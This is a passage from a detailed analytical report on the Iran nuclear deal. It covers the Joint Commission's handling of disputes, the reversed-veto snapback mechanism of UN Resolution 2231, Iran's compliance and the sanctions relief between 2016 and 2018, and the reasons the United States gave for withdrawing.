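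They were right that the Commission had made the limit easier for Iran to meet, since Iran could run its plant at full speed without finding customers first. But the military risk was small, because the heavy water was in another country and Iran had disabled its only suitable reactor. The arrangement lasted into the Trump administration. Kayhan Life (2017) reported that in June 2017 Iran was preparing to send out another 20 tonnes, and that the United States and its allies still accepted storage in Oman.

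The formal mechanism played no visible part in ending the overrun. Iran shipped out the surplus 11 days after inspectors measured it, sooner than the 15 days the Commission would first have had to resolve a complaint. An accurate measurement, public criticism and an easy way to comply were enough to get Iran back under the limit.

### Decisions behind closed doors

The Commission also settled several questions before they could become complaints, and for most of 2016 it did so in secret. On 21 December, Albright and Stricker reported that nearly all members wanted to publish the decisions but that Iran was using the consensus rule to prevent it. The same day, the EEAS sent eight of the documents to the IAEA for publication, as the IAEA's *Communication Dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* records. The participants hoped to dispel suspicions that Iran was cheating, according to RFE/RL's *Iran,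 World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016).

Several of the decisions concerned which uranium counted towards the 300-kilogram limit. When the powers concluded the deal, Iran had more than 100 kilograms of waste containing low-enriched uranium, RFE/RL reported. The Commission agreed not to count waste from which Iran could not recover the uranium, provided that for 15 years Iran built no plant capable of recovering it. The documents published by the IAEA also exempt small laboratory samples and reference materials.

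Another *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) dealt with hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling highly radioactive material. A state can use them to extract plutonium from spent fuel, so the deal limited new and existing cells to six cubic metres unless the Commission approved larger ones. The Commission approved 19 larger cells that Iran already had, the largest of which measured about 47 cubic metres each. Iran could use them only for purposes such as making medical isotopes, and the IAEA had to keep verifying this.

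A third problem was uranium stuck inside the equipment at a plant that turns enriched uranium gas into powder. In November 2016 the IAEA and Iran were still discussing how to count it. Two months later the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2017) set a method. Iran would run depleted uranium through the equipment until what came out was no richer than natural uranium. Once the IAEA had verified this, the uranium left inside would no longer count. Iran had 120 days to finish.

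Albright and Stricker saw some of these decisions as changes to the deal's limits, while the Commission described them as a "common understanding" of what the commitments covered. For the waste and the stuck uranium, the Commission's description is fair, because material that Iran cannot recover does not shorten breakout time. The secrecy is harder to defend. During 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran's stock "did not exceed 300 kg", and readers could not have known that the participants had agreed to leave some uranium out of the count. Publishing the rules at the start would have harmed Iran little and prevented some suspicion about the deal.

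### Iran's complaints about sanctions

Iran first brought a dispute over sanctions to the Commission in December 2016, after the US Congress extended the Iran Sanctions Act, one of the laws behind American secondary sanctions. The Obama administration argued that the extension was consistent with the deal, while Iranian officials called it a violation. Iran asked for a Commission meeting on 16 December, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Extends Iran Sanctions*.

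The meeting took place on 10 January 2017, 25 days later, although Annex IV calls for one within a week. The sanctions working group and American and Iranian experts had met beforehand at Iran's request, according to ISNA's *JCPOA Joint Commission statement* (2017). The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Press release on behalf of the Joint Commission of the JCPOA* (2017) records a US assurance that the extension did not affect the lifting of sanctions. Iran's chief negotiator, Abbas Araqchi, then said that Iran did not intend to invoke the dispute mechanism, Nasralla (2017) reported in *Iran Drops Threat to Retaliate for U.S. Extension of Iran Sanctions Act*. The complaint ended there because the waivers were still in force and Iran had not yet lost any trade, although the US administration that gave the assurance had ten days left in office.

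The next complaint was about actual sanctions, which the United States began restoring after it left the deal in May 2018. Iran turned to the remaining participants. In *Dr. Zarif Letter to UN Secretary General*, Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif wrote that Iran had started the paragraph 36 procedure on 10 May 2018 but had held off on using its remedy. He also claimed a separate, immediate right under paragraph 26, which records Iran's position that renewed sanctions would be grounds to stop performing its commitments.

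The E3 denied that any such complaint existed. In January 2020 their foreign ministers stated that Iran had "never triggered" the mechanism and had no legal grounds to exceed the deal's limits. In a 2025 letter, Iran's Foreign Ministry again dated the complaint to 10 May 2018, and said that Iran reaffirmed it on 21 August 2018 and that Commission meetings followed. The letter also quotes the E3 as saying that Iran first used the mechanism in July 2020.

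The disagreement mattered because the deal allowed a government that had gone through the procedure to stop performing. Paragraph 36 prescribes no form for a referral, and the Commission met in private, so each side could keep to its own account. Even an undisputed referral would probably have achieved little. The Commission could discuss the effects of American sanctions, but the United States had withdrawn from the deal, and the remaining members had no power to lift them.

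In his statement *JCPOA* (2020), the EU's High Representative, Josep Borrell, confirmed that on 3 July 2020 he had received a complaint from Iran about France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3). Two weeks later, when the first 15 days were almost over, pandemic travel restrictions had kept the Commission from holding a regular meeting. The UK government replied in *JCPoA implementation* (2020), where it blamed "systematic Iranian non-compliance" and told Iran to engage with the complaint that the E3 had already made against it.

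### The European referral of January 2020

The E3 had made that complaint on 14 January 2020. By then Iran had announced five reductions in its compliance. In the fifth, on 5 January, it abandoned the limit on centrifuge numbers and declared that its programme faced no more "operational restrictions". The three governments had warned Iran at a Commission meeting on 6 December 2019 that they might use the mechanism. In their *Joint statement by the Foreign Ministers* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2020), they wrote that they wanted to preserve the deal and were not joining the American campaign of "maximum pressure".

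Russia saw "no reason for this step" and warned that it could make a return to the original deal impossible, according to Iran Watch's *Comment by the Information and Press Department* (2020). Russia had reason to worry, because any of the three European governments could have gone to the Security Council once the procedure ended. Without extensions, the Commission's first 15 days would have ended on 29 January and the whole procedure on 18 February.

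The procedure never got that far. On 24 January, ten days after the referral, Borrell (2020) announced in *Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell following consultations with JCPOA participants* that the participants agreed they needed more time. He extended the timeline without giving a new end date, acknowledged "differences on modalities", and announced expert talks on both Iran's nuclear steps and the effects of the American withdrawal. The E3 gave up a deadline that would have forced a decision within weeks, because they did not want to restore UN sanctions and end the deal they were trying to save.

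On 16 November 2019, Iran itself told the IAEA that its stock of heavy water had passed the 130-tonne limit, and by the following March it had 132.7 tonnes. The limit and the inspectors were the same as in 2016, when Iran had removed a smaller excess within days. But in 2016 Iran was still receiving sanctions relief and had good reason to settle a minor dispute. By late 2019 it had lost most of that relief and was deliberately exceeding limits as what it called remedial measures. The Commission could help governments that wanted to keep the deal agree on what it required, but it could not offer Iran a replacement for the oil sales and banking links that the United States had cut off.

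The European complaint remained open. According to the EEAS, the E3 wrote to the coordinator in September 2023 that Iran had been in breach since 2019 and that the mechanism had not resolved the issue. When the E3 went to the Security Council in 2025, one of the legal disputes was whether this unfinished procedure satisfied paragraph 36.

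## How did the snapback avoid the Security Council veto?

A government that could not resolve a complaint in the Joint Commission could take it to the UN Security Council. Under the Council's ordinary rules, Russia or China could then have vetoed any new sanctions on Iran. Resolution 2231 avoided this by having the Council vote on whether to keep the old sanctions lifted. If the members failed to agree, the sanctions returned, so a veto would restore them rather than block them.

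### The reversed vote

The Council needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto to end a measure, just as it does to start one. A permanent member can therefore keep a resolution in force by vetoing its repeal. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, calls this the "reverse veto", a term she takes from the lawyer David Caron. After the first Gulf War, the United States used it to stop the Council from easing sanctions on Iraq. It could also have vetoed an end to the sanctions on Iran.

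Lifting those sanctions would normally have meant giving up this advantage. The snapback preserved it by requiring the members who wanted to keep the relief to win a vote once a participant state had complained. They needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so they could be defeated by one veto or by seven members voting no or abstaining.

Gérard Araud, then French ambassador in Washington and previously France's representative at the UN, called the snapback an "inversed veto procedure" in the Atlantic Council's *Snapback*. He considered it a key part of the deal because he had seen many attempts at compromise fail in the Security Council.

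### Thirty days from notification to sanctions

Paragraph 10 of the resolution encourages the participants to settle disputes through the deal's own procedures, which took 35 days unless they agreed to extend them. The snapback begins under paragraph 11, when a participant state notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council does not have to find a breach.

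Suppose the United Kingdom sends its notification on 1 March.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The United Kingdom notifies the Council. |
| 1–10 | 2–11 March | Any Council member may submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. |
| After 10 | From 12 March | If no member has done so, the Council's president must submit a draft. |
| By 30 | 31 March | The Council must vote. |
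| End of 30 | Midnight GMT, as 31 March ends | The old sanctions apply again unless the Council has adopted the draft. |

The Council's presidency rotates among its members every month, so a country friendly to Iran could hold it. But that country could not preserve the sanctions relief by refusing to hold a vote. Under paragraph 12, the sanctions return if the Council "does not adopt" a resolution to keep them lifted, whatever the reason. Blocking the vote would only take away the chance to pass that resolution.

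| What happens within the 30 days | Result |
|---|---|
| The draft gets at least nine votes and no veto | Sanctions stay lifted. |
| The draft gets at least nine votes, but a permanent member votes against it | Sanctions return. |
| The draft gets fewer than nine votes | Sanctions return, and no one needs a veto. |
| The Council does not vote | Sanctions return. |
| The notifying state tells the Council that the issue is resolved | Sanctions stay lifted without a vote. |
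| The Council adopts some other decision, such as a delay | That decision applies. |

Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, explained the second of these outcomes to Le Monde in July 2015. A state that doubts Iran's compliance forces a vote on reaffirming the sanctions relief and then vetoes it, a mechanism Fabius admitted was "subtle." Worldcrunch published the interview in English, and Ricochet's *France and the Iranian Nuclear Deal* reprinted it.

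Only the notifying state can stop the 30-day countdown without a vote. Paragraph 13 urges Iran and the other states involved to resolve the issue in that time, but the countdown continues if Iran corrects the breach and the notifying state is still not satisfied. This gives that state strong bargaining power for a month. Everyone else has to rely on the end of paragraph 12, "unless the Security Council decides otherwise", and that decision again needs nine votes and no veto. UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025) reported that China and Russia tried to get such a decision in September 2025 by proposing a six-month extension, which the Council voted down.

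These 30 days and the 35 days of the complaint procedure add up to 65. Galbraith rightly calls that a minimum, because the participants could extend the first stage and the complaining government could wait as long as it liked before going to the Council. When Le Monde's interviewer asked Fabius whether Iran would have "a maximum of 65 days" to hide its work, he replied that modern surveillance would still find traces of forbidden work. The delay was tolerable while breakout time was a year, since a government that acted at once would still have had about 300 days left. It would be much harder to accept after Iran had built up its stockpile and centrifuges.

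### Germany's notification and other states' vetoes

Galbraith calls a clause like this a "trigger termination", because it lets someone other than the Council end part of a resolution. She describes such clauses by who can act, what standard they must apply and how long the change takes. Under Resolution 2231, any participant state can act if it believes there has been a significant breach, and the change takes 30 days.

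The Council had rarely given away this power before, and when it did, it gave it to the UN Secretary-General under specific conditions. In 1999, for instance, it decided that certain sanctions on the Taliban would end once the Secretary-General reported that the Taliban had handed over Osama bin Laden. Resolution 2231 appears to be the first to give the power to individual states. President Obama cited this power in defending the deal, telling Americans in August 2015 that "America can trigger snapback on our own."

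Germany could start the process but could not guarantee that sanctions would return, because it is not a permanent member of the Council and in most years has no seat. If Germany had sent a notification and nine members had then voted to keep the sanctions lifted, it would have needed France, the United Kingdom or the United States to veto the resolution. This was a small handicap in practice, since the first two were its partners in the E3. No veto is needed if the draft gets fewer than nine votes, as happened in 2025.

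The power to notify is separate from the power to veto. By September 2025 the United States had been out of the deal for seven years, but it was still a permanent member of the Security Council, and Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) expected it to veto the draft if nine members supported it.

The EU, unlike Germany, could not notify the Council itself. Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal refer to any "participant", which includes the EU, but the resolution allows only a "participant State" to notify the Council. Galbraith could not establish why the wording changed. She suggests that it made little practical difference, since France, Germany and the United Kingdom could each act when the EU wanted to.

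The word "believes" sets a low standard, but in her view it still requires good faith. If a state plainly did not believe its own accusation, other governments could treat the snapback as invalid and keep applying Resolution 2231. She concludes that this protects against arbitrary use well enough to make the clause lawful, "though with little room to spare". But the resolution names no one to decide whether a state acted in good faith, so governments that disagree can each follow their own reading.

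### What returns and what does not

Under paragraph 12, "all of the provisions" of the six resolutions of 2006 to 2010 apply again "in the same manner as they applied before". Iran must again stop all enrichment. The arms embargo and missile restrictions also return, although they had already expired under the deal's schedule (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The snapback therefore restores the restrictions of mid-2015 rather than only those in force the day before the breach.

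The special channel for approving Iran's nuclear purchases closes at the same moment. A few exemptions remain, so other states may still help Iran rebuild the Arak reactor to the safer design, convert two groups of centrifuges at Fordow to make stable isotopes, or ship out surplus enriched uranium in return for natural uranium. These exemptions make sense because the work limits Iran's ability to make a bomb.

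The snapback restores only UN sanctions; European and American sanctions need separate decisions in Brussels and Washington. The UN sanctions also depend on each state's customs officers, banks and courts for enforcement, so Russia and China could decline to enforce them even though they could not veto their return. Kelsey Davenport, an arms control specialist interviewed in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*, warned that the Council has "little leverage to compel states" to carry out its resolutions.

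Paragraphs 14 and 15 protect companies that did business with Iran while the sanctions were lifted. The Council may not punish them retroactively for lawful business, and the restored sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts signed earlier. But a contract is protected only if the work is consistent with the deal, Resolution 2231 and "the previous resolutions". Read literally, this condition leaves little protection for work that the old resolutions would have forbidden. A contract to deliver tanks, for example, would not be protected even if a company had signed it after the arms embargo expired. In paragraph 29, the Council also asks all states to ensure that Iran cannot claim compensation when sanctions prevent a company from completing a contract.

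In paragraph 13, the Council also "notes" Iran's statement that it would treat restored sanctions, "in whole or in part", as grounds to stop performing its commitments. The Council did not endorse the statement by noting it, but every government knew in advance what Iran intended. If a state used the snapback to punish a breach, Iran would probably abandon whatever nuclear limits it was still observing.

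Under paragraph 8, these provisions would end on Termination Day, 18 October 2025. The 30 days had to finish first, so a state had to send its notification by about the middle of September. Paragraph 9 cancels the expiry if the sanctions have already come back. They then continue with no end date, and lifting them takes an ordinary resolution that any permanent member can veto. A snapback in the final weeks could therefore deny Iran the permanent sanctions relief it would have gained on Termination Day.

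### Where the idea came from

The negotiators had to reconcile Iran's demand for early relief with Western reluctance to give up the UN sanctions. According to Fabius (2016), in *La genèse de l'accord du 14 juillet 2015 sur le nucléaire iranien*, the Americans proposed lifting sanctions in stages and by category in March 2014. Abbas Araqchi, negotiating for Iran, insisted that "almost all" of them be lifted on the first day. That September, President Hassan Rouhani pressed European leaders in New York for all sanctions to be lifted immediately.

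The Americans then suggested a formula they called "stand-alone". The Council would appear to repeal its old resolutions, but the six powers would move the content of those resolutions into a separate document, which the resolution endorsing the deal would make binding on other states. The French doubted that this was legally solid and thought it would leave it unclear whether the sanctions still applied. Resolution 2231 kept something close to this formula. Its temporary restrictions on arms, missiles and nuclear goods are in a statement by the six powers and the EU, attached as Annex B, and paragraph 7 requires all states to comply with most of that statement.

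The formula did not provide a way to restore sanctions after a breach, and in May 2015 Western governments were still seeking one. Russia and China traditionally disliked automatic measures, according to The Moscow Times. By July the participants had agreed on a text, but they have since given conflicting accounts of who devised it.

Fabius claimed some of the credit in July 2015, saying that France had "worked hard to offer and put through" an automatic mechanism. Ten years later, after the E3 had used it, neither Russia nor Iran wanted credit for it. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that it came from direct talks between his Iranian and American counterparts, Mohammad Javad Zarif and John Kerry. In Iran Watch's *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's remarks and answers to media questions* (2025), he argues that Iran accepted such an "exotic" mechanism because it was sure it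 would never violate the deal. In October 2025 he called the clause a "legal trap" and largely Zarif's creation. According to NIAC's *Zarif and Lavrov*, he said that Russia had been surprised but saw no reason to object to something Iran had accepted.

Zarif answered that the clause had replaced a much worse plan from Russia and France. By his account, Kerry proposed suspending the old resolutions for only six months at a time and letting any two Council members call a vote to end the arrangement. The New Region reported that when Zarif asked whether Kerry was insulting his intelligence, Kerry said the idea was Lavrov's.

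Fabius was defending a new deal against critics when he spoke, and Lavrov and Zarif were each trying to avoid blame for its collapse. Their accounts are at least partly compatible. France could have pressed for automatic restoration, Russia could have favoured a short renewable suspension, and Kerry and Zarif could have settled the final wording between them. The reporting from May 2015 supports only the first of these points, that Western governments wanted sanctions to return automatically.

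If Zarif is right that the alternative was relief that lapsed every six months unless renewed, he did obtain something better. One permanent member could have ended that relief by refusing to renew it, without accusing Iran of anything. Under the snapback, relief continued until a participant state alleged a significant breach. According to Iran International, Zarif also said the clause was meant to stop any single country from using its veto to block or extend sanctions. The clause did prevent a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but it still allowed a single permanent member to use its veto to bring them back.

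Russia and China still gave up a veto that would have protected Iran. Araud called this "an unprecedented flexibility" by the permanent members. The end date limited what they conceded, and paragraph 27 of Resolution 2231 may have helped too, since under it the deal's provisions set no precedent for any other state or for international law. All 15 Council members voted for the resolution, and Galbraith found that none questioned the snapback clause during the debate. She expected the clause to serve as a model despite the disclaimer. The disclaimer prevents a government from arguing that the resolution entitles it to the same treatment, but the Council can still adopt a similar clause whenever its members agree.

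### The same device in trade disputes

By 2015, the World Trade Organization (WTO) had used a reversed vote for 20 years. Under the trade agreement that preceded it, governments adopted a dispute panel's ruling only by consensus, so the losing side could block it. Since 1995, members have adopted a ruling unless they decide by consensus to reject it. The winner would have to join that consensus, so rejection is almost impossible. Likewise, if the losing government does not comply, the winner may impose trade penalties unless members reject its request by consensus.

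Under this rule, any WTO member, however small, can carry a complaint through to the end, which Germany could not do alone in the Security Council. But a WTO complainant must first persuade an independent panel that a breach occurred, while a participant in the Iran deal only had to believe one had. Trade penalties must also match the harm done, and an arbitrator settles disputes over the amount.

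The WTO's experience shows that governments can bypass a reversed vote if an earlier step on which it depends is disabled. WTO members appoint the judges of the Appellate Body by ordinary consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. A losing government could then file an appeal that no one would decide, which kept the ruling from reaching the members for adoption.

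### One penalty, for one side

The snapback can only restore all the lifted UN sanctions together. A participant state cannot use it to restore the missile restrictions alone, or to impose sanctions that last only until Iran ships out its surplus uranium. The Council could agree on a partial measure, but any permanent member could veto it. A government facing a moderate breach therefore has to choose between restoring all the UN sanctions and leaving them lifted.

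Because of this simplicity, no one had to negotiate which sanctions matched which breach, and Iran could not expect a small penalty for a large violation. But a government may hesitate to use a penalty that could end the whole agreement. Galbraith predicted in 2015 that states might rarely activate clauses like this, because doing so could hurt them politically and have side effects, and that the threat might be more useful to them than the act. The E3's conduct fits her prediction, since they waited about six years after Iran's first breaches before they notified the Council. A schedule of partial penalties, agreed in advance, might have given them an option short of full snapback, although the negotiators would have had to settle it along with everything else in 2015.

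Galbraith also thought that future clauses should usually be harder for one state to activate. The Council could require two permanent members to act together under a more specific standard, or give the decision to the Secretary-General. Caron's original 1993 proposal would have let a large majority of the Council end a resolution without any veto. Any of these rules would have made an arbitrary snapback less likely, but also made the threat less certain, and Western governments wanted a certain threat.

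Iran had no equivalent way to penalize the other parties. As a participant state, it could in theory have notified the Council that the United States or the Europeans were not meeting their commitments. But if the Council had then failed to adopt a resolution, UN sanctions would have returned on Iran itself. Iran had no suspended penalties against the other side to restore, and no vote could have made the United States renew its sanctions waivers.

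Iran's remaining option was to stop observing the nuclear limits, but in 2019 France denied that the deal allowed this, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *The Iranian nuclear issue*. If Iran reduced its compliance in response to lost sanctions relief, any other participant state could therefore call that a breach and start the 30-day snapback period.

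## Did both sides perform between 2016 and 2018?

While the United States was in the deal, Iran did not use its one remedy, which was to stop observing the nuclear limits. In each of its ten quarterly reports between February 2016 and May 2018, the IAEA found Iran's uranium stock, enrichment level and number of centrifuges within the limits. The United States and the EU kept their sanctions lifted over the same period. Iran's oil trade recovered quickly, but large Western banks stayed away, and Iranian leaders complained that the relief was worth much less than they had expected.

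### Measurements in Iran

The deal limited Iran to 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas. About a third of that weight is fluorine, so the IAEA counted the limit as 202.8 kilograms of uranium. In its first four reports, the IAEA confirmed only that Iran had stayed below the limit. From February 2017, it also reported how much Iran held.

| Date | Enriched uranium | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
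| 18 February 2017 | 101.7 kg | 50% |
| 27 May 2017 | 79.8 kg | 39% |
| 21 August 2017 | 88.4 kg | 44% |
| 5 November 2017 | 96.7 kg | 48% |
| 12 February 2018 | 109.5 kg | 54% |
| 14 May 2018 | 123.9 kg | 61% |

The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, attributed the extra detail to the decisions the Joint Commission had just published, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Provides More Detail on Iran* (2017). The United States welcomed the change. Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, asked for future reports to be "as concise as possible" and objected to the release of information he considered confidential.

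Iran's margin in February 2017 was narrower than the table suggests. In *Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Halves After Flirting with Limit*, Murphy (2017) reported for Reuters that the figure left out 99.9 kilograms stuck in equipment at a plant in Isfahan, which the Commission had agreed not to count. Counting that material would have put Iran at 201.6 kilograms, only 1.2 below the limit. The Commission had also excluded some waste, so someone who rejected both exclusions could argue that Iran had been over the limit.

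The margin soon widened because Iran diluted 35.7 kilograms of uranium it had recovered earlier from the same plant. The IAEA verified that Iran had done this by late May. The stock then grew by about 44 kilograms over the next year because Iran kept enriching uranium at Natanz. At that pace, Iran would have had to dilute or export uranium again by early 2020.

In these years Iran never enriched uranium above 3.67 percent, kept no nuclear material at Fordow and ran no more than 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz. The agency's figures show that Iran replaced a total of 409 broken centrifuges there. It took all the replacements from the monitored store and built no new ones. In the agency's reports, Iran exceeded only the heavy water limit, twice and by less than a tonne each time.

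IAEA inspectors could enter the enrichment halls at Natanz every day if they asked. They also visited other sites and locations under the Additional Protocol, and from November 2017 the agency reported that it had been to all those it needed to see. In May 2018 it added that "timely and proactive cooperation" by Iran would make such visits easier, which suggests that some had taken longer than inspectors wanted. The agency put the cost of all its extra work in Iran at €9.2 million a year.

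The agency was less definite about secret work. From May 2016 onward, every report described its evaluation of possible undeclared nuclear material or activities in Iran as "ongoing". The deal also banned several kinds of research useful for designing a bomb, such as computer simulations of a nuclear explosion. After the February 2017 report, Albright's group, the Institute for Science and International Security, complained in its *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* that inspectors were not yet checking this ban and would have to visit military sites to do so. The agency's next report listed the ban among the commitments it was verifying, but neither that report nor the following four described what inspectors had checked.

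The US government could have used the dispute resolution mechanism if it had thought Iran was breaking the deal, but Mallard and Sabet (2021) point out in *Compliance and Enforcement* that it never did so while it was a participant. There is strong evidence that Iran kept to the limits at its declared sites, but weaker evidence that it had no secret programme, because the agency had not finished looking.

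### Oil, growth and frozen money

Presidents Obama and Trump both renewed the American sanctions waivers when they fell due, and Trump last did so in January 2018. Iran's crude oil exports rose from a little over a million barrels a day under sanctions to more than two million in 2017.

Iran's economy grew by 7.4 percent in the first half of the Iranian year 2016/17, which began in March, after a recession the year before (International Monetary Fund [IMF], 2017). Oil led the recovery, and growth outside the oil industry averaged only 0.9 percent. The IMF, which reviews its members' economies, blamed the slow growth outside oil on continued difficulty in getting finance and on weaknesses in Iran's own banks and economy.

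Other industries began to catch up the next year. An IMF (2017) team that visited in December forecast growth of 4.2 percent for 2017/18 and urged Iran to reform its financial sector. In March 2018 the IMF (2018) raised the forecast to 4.3 percent as construction and services recovered. Inflation averaged 9.9 percent, and unemployment had fallen to 11.7 percent. Unemployment remained particularly high among women and young people, so many Iranians would have seen little improvement in their lives.

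Iran also regained access to money held in foreign banks. Its reserves abroad exceeded $100 billion, but in July 2015 the US Treasury secretary, Jack Lew, estimated that Iran would have free use of only about $50 billion. Iran had committed much of the rest to projects with China or lent it to Iranian companies that could not repay. Critics of the deal often overstated what Iran could spend by citing the larger figure.

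Long-term investment arrived more slowly. Airbus agreed in December 2016 to sell Iran's national airline 100 aircraft, and had delivered three by the time the United States left the deal. The French oil company Total signed a contract in July 2017 to develop part of the South Pars gas field. Projects like these depend on banks far more than oil sales do. A refiner pays for a cargo within weeks, while a gas field needs years of borrowing. The lender may lose its money if sanctions return before the borrower has repaid.

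### Why large banks stayed away

Foreign banks hesitated to restore their links with Iran in 2016, according to The Iran Primer's *IMF Report on Iran's Economy*. They were now allowed to do most kinds of business with Iran, but the remaining American sanctions made it risky.

Suppose a German company sold Iran a turbine. A payment in dollars would normally pass through a bank in New York, and US primary sanctions still barred American banks from handling it. A payment in euros was lawful, but the company's bank had to make sure that the buyer did not belong to the Revolutionary Guards, the Iranian military force whose businesses were still under secondary sanctions. This was hard to check because the Guards had interests across the economy, often held through other firms. The bank would earn only a modest fee, and it could lose its access to the dollar if it made a mistake.

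Banks had seen what a violation could cost. In 2012 HSBC paid $1.9 billion over money laundering and sanctions violations. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. Iran's banks, isolated for years, also fell short of international standards. In June 2016 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the rules against money laundering, suspended its countermeasures against Iran but kept the country on its blacklist.

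In May 2016 John Kerry, Obama's secretary of state, met European bankers in London and tried to reassure them that they were free to do lawful business with Iran. That same week Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that his bank would take on no new business in Iran. Levey, who had run the US Treasury's sanctions policy, objected that Washington was urging European banks to do what it still forbade American banks to do.

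In October 2016 the Treasury issued guidance that clarified existing rules. For example, foreign banks could process dollar payments involving Iran as long as no part of the transaction passed through the American financial system. But the guidance could not bind the next president, and it did not cover regulators in New York State, who had imposed their own fines. A bank considering a ten-year loan still had to guess what the rules would be years later.

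### Relief "on paper"

In April 2016, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei complained that the United States allowed foreign banks to deal with Iran on paper but frightened them away in practice. Secretary of State John Kerry replied that the United States was not blocking any business the deal permitted. American officials argued that companies had other reasons to hesitate, including Iran's missile tests, its corruption and its opaque banks.

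The IMF's findings partly support both governments, since it blamed Iran's domestic weaknesses as well as the shortage of finance. The United States lifted the sanctions it had promised to lift, and it had never promised that banks would do business with Iran. But the sanctions it kept were one of the main reasons banks stayed away, so Khamenei had a fair point about what the relief was worth.

Iran's complaint became stronger in July 2017, when the White House said that President Trump had urged other leaders at the G20 summit to stop doing business with Iran. In paragraph 29 of the deal, the United States had promised to avoid policies specifically intended to harm the normalisation of trade with Iran. Trump was still renewing the sanctions waivers that left companies free to trade with Iran.

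High hopes made the disappointment worse. In *An Obituary for the JCPOA*, Tabaar (2025) writes that many Iranians saw the deal more as "a ticket to improved relations with the United States" than as arms control. He describes lasting resentment that Iran's early compliance did not bring the promised benefits, although he blames most of it on the American withdrawal and Europe's failure to resist the sanctions that followed.

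### What the limits left out

Many of the deal's opponents cared less about whether Iran was complying than about what the deal left it free to do. According to Tabaar, American Republicans objected that Obama had eased sanctions and released Iran's money without getting the nuclear programme permanently dismantled. Iran's rivals in the Middle East saw the deal as rewarding Iran for its conduct in the region, and wanted a broader agreement that also covered its missiles and its support for armed groups abroad.

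The IAEA's reports could not settle these objections. The deal placed no limits on missiles, and Resolution 2231 only called upon Iran not to work on ballistic missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons. Tabaar reports that some Iranians who defend the deal have since claimed it gave Iran ten years to build up the missiles and drones it used against Israel in 2025, a claim that critics can use against the deal.

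Iran's compliance did not resolve the objection to the expiry dates either, because the restrictions would end on schedule if Iran kept to them. Once most of the nuclear limits had lapsed, Iran could have enriched as much uranium as it liked, although its programme would still have been subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspections and the ban on weapons-related research, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

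Iran was already preparing for the deal's restrictions to ease. In January 2017 it began testing a single IR-8 centrifuge with uranium, which the deal allowed. According to the Arms Control Association, an Iranian spokesman claimed that the machine was 20 times as productive as the IR-1 and that Iran expected to mass-produce it once restrictions eased after eight years. A year later Iran told the IAEA that it planned to build nuclear propulsion for ships. Ship reactors often use uranium enriched well above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent, so the plan could have given Iran a civilian reason to enrich further. When inspectors asked for details, Iran answered that the plan would involve no facility for the first five years.

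Supporters of the deal reply that it should be compared with other arms control agreements. Tabaar quotes Steven Miller, an arms control scholar at Harvard, as saying that "no other state has ever willingly accepted as many constraints" on its nuclear programme. A deal that also covered missiles and regional allies would have had to offer Iran more in return, and might never have been reached. The critics' concern about expiry is harder to dismiss, because the deal postponed an Iranian enrichment industry without ruling it out, and two years of good conduct did not change that.

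### What kept Iran within the limits

Between 2016 and 2018, Iran was earning money from oil, and any participant state could start the snapback if Iran broke the limits. Both gave Iran a reason to comply, and its behaviour in those years cannot show which mattered more.

Iran's later actions give a better indication of why it had kept to the uranium limits. It began breaking them only after it had lost most of its sanctions relief, although the E3 could still use the snapback. This suggests that the relief had done more than the threat of snapback to keep Iran compliant, unless Iran had judged that the E3 would not carry out the threat.

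Some parts of the deal went untested while both sides were performing. The IAEA never publicly invoked the 24-day procedure for gaining access to a suspect site. The promised requests to Congress and Iran's parliament were not due until 2023. Total signed a 20-year contract, and the United States left the deal ten months later.

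## What could the deal do when the United States left?

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and ordered the US sanctions lifted under it to be restored within 180 days. The deal had no way to stop him or penalize the United States for leaving. The other participants stayed in and tried to keep trade with Iran going, with little success. Iran waited a year before exceeding the deal's limits, and by late 2022 it held about 18 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. Talks on restoring the deal failed, partly because Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not leave again, which no US president could give.

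### Washington's reasons

A 2015 US law required the president to tell Congress every 90 days whether Iran was complying and whether the sanctions relief was still justified. Trump certified both points twice in 2017 but refused in October. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Ceasing United States Participation*, Trump (2018) explains that he could not find the relief "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done. His refusal gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions under a fast procedure, but Congress did not restore them. In January 2018 Trump set a deadline of 12 May for fixing the deal's "disastrous flaws", and he withdrew from the deal on 8 May.

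Trump's speech that day, *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2018), contains most of his objections. The memorandum adds the complaint about heavy water.

| Objection | What the deal required |
|---|---|
| The nuclear limits expire | The participants had agreed the expiry dates. |
| Iran develops missiles | Nothing. Resolution 2231 only called upon Iran to refrain from some missile work. |
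| Iran supports armed groups abroad | Nothing. |
| Inspectors have no unqualified right to enter military sites | Iran had to accept the 24-day access procedure, which the IAEA had not publicly invoked. |
| Israel had published files on Iran's past weapons work | Iran had to cooperate with an IAEA inquiry, which closed in December 2015. |
| Iran twice exceeded the heavy water limit in 2016 | Iran had to export its surplus, and it did so both times. |

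Most of these were objections to what the deal contained or left out. Trump argued that Iran could soon be on the verge of a bomb "even if Iran fully complies", so better compliance would not have satisfied him.

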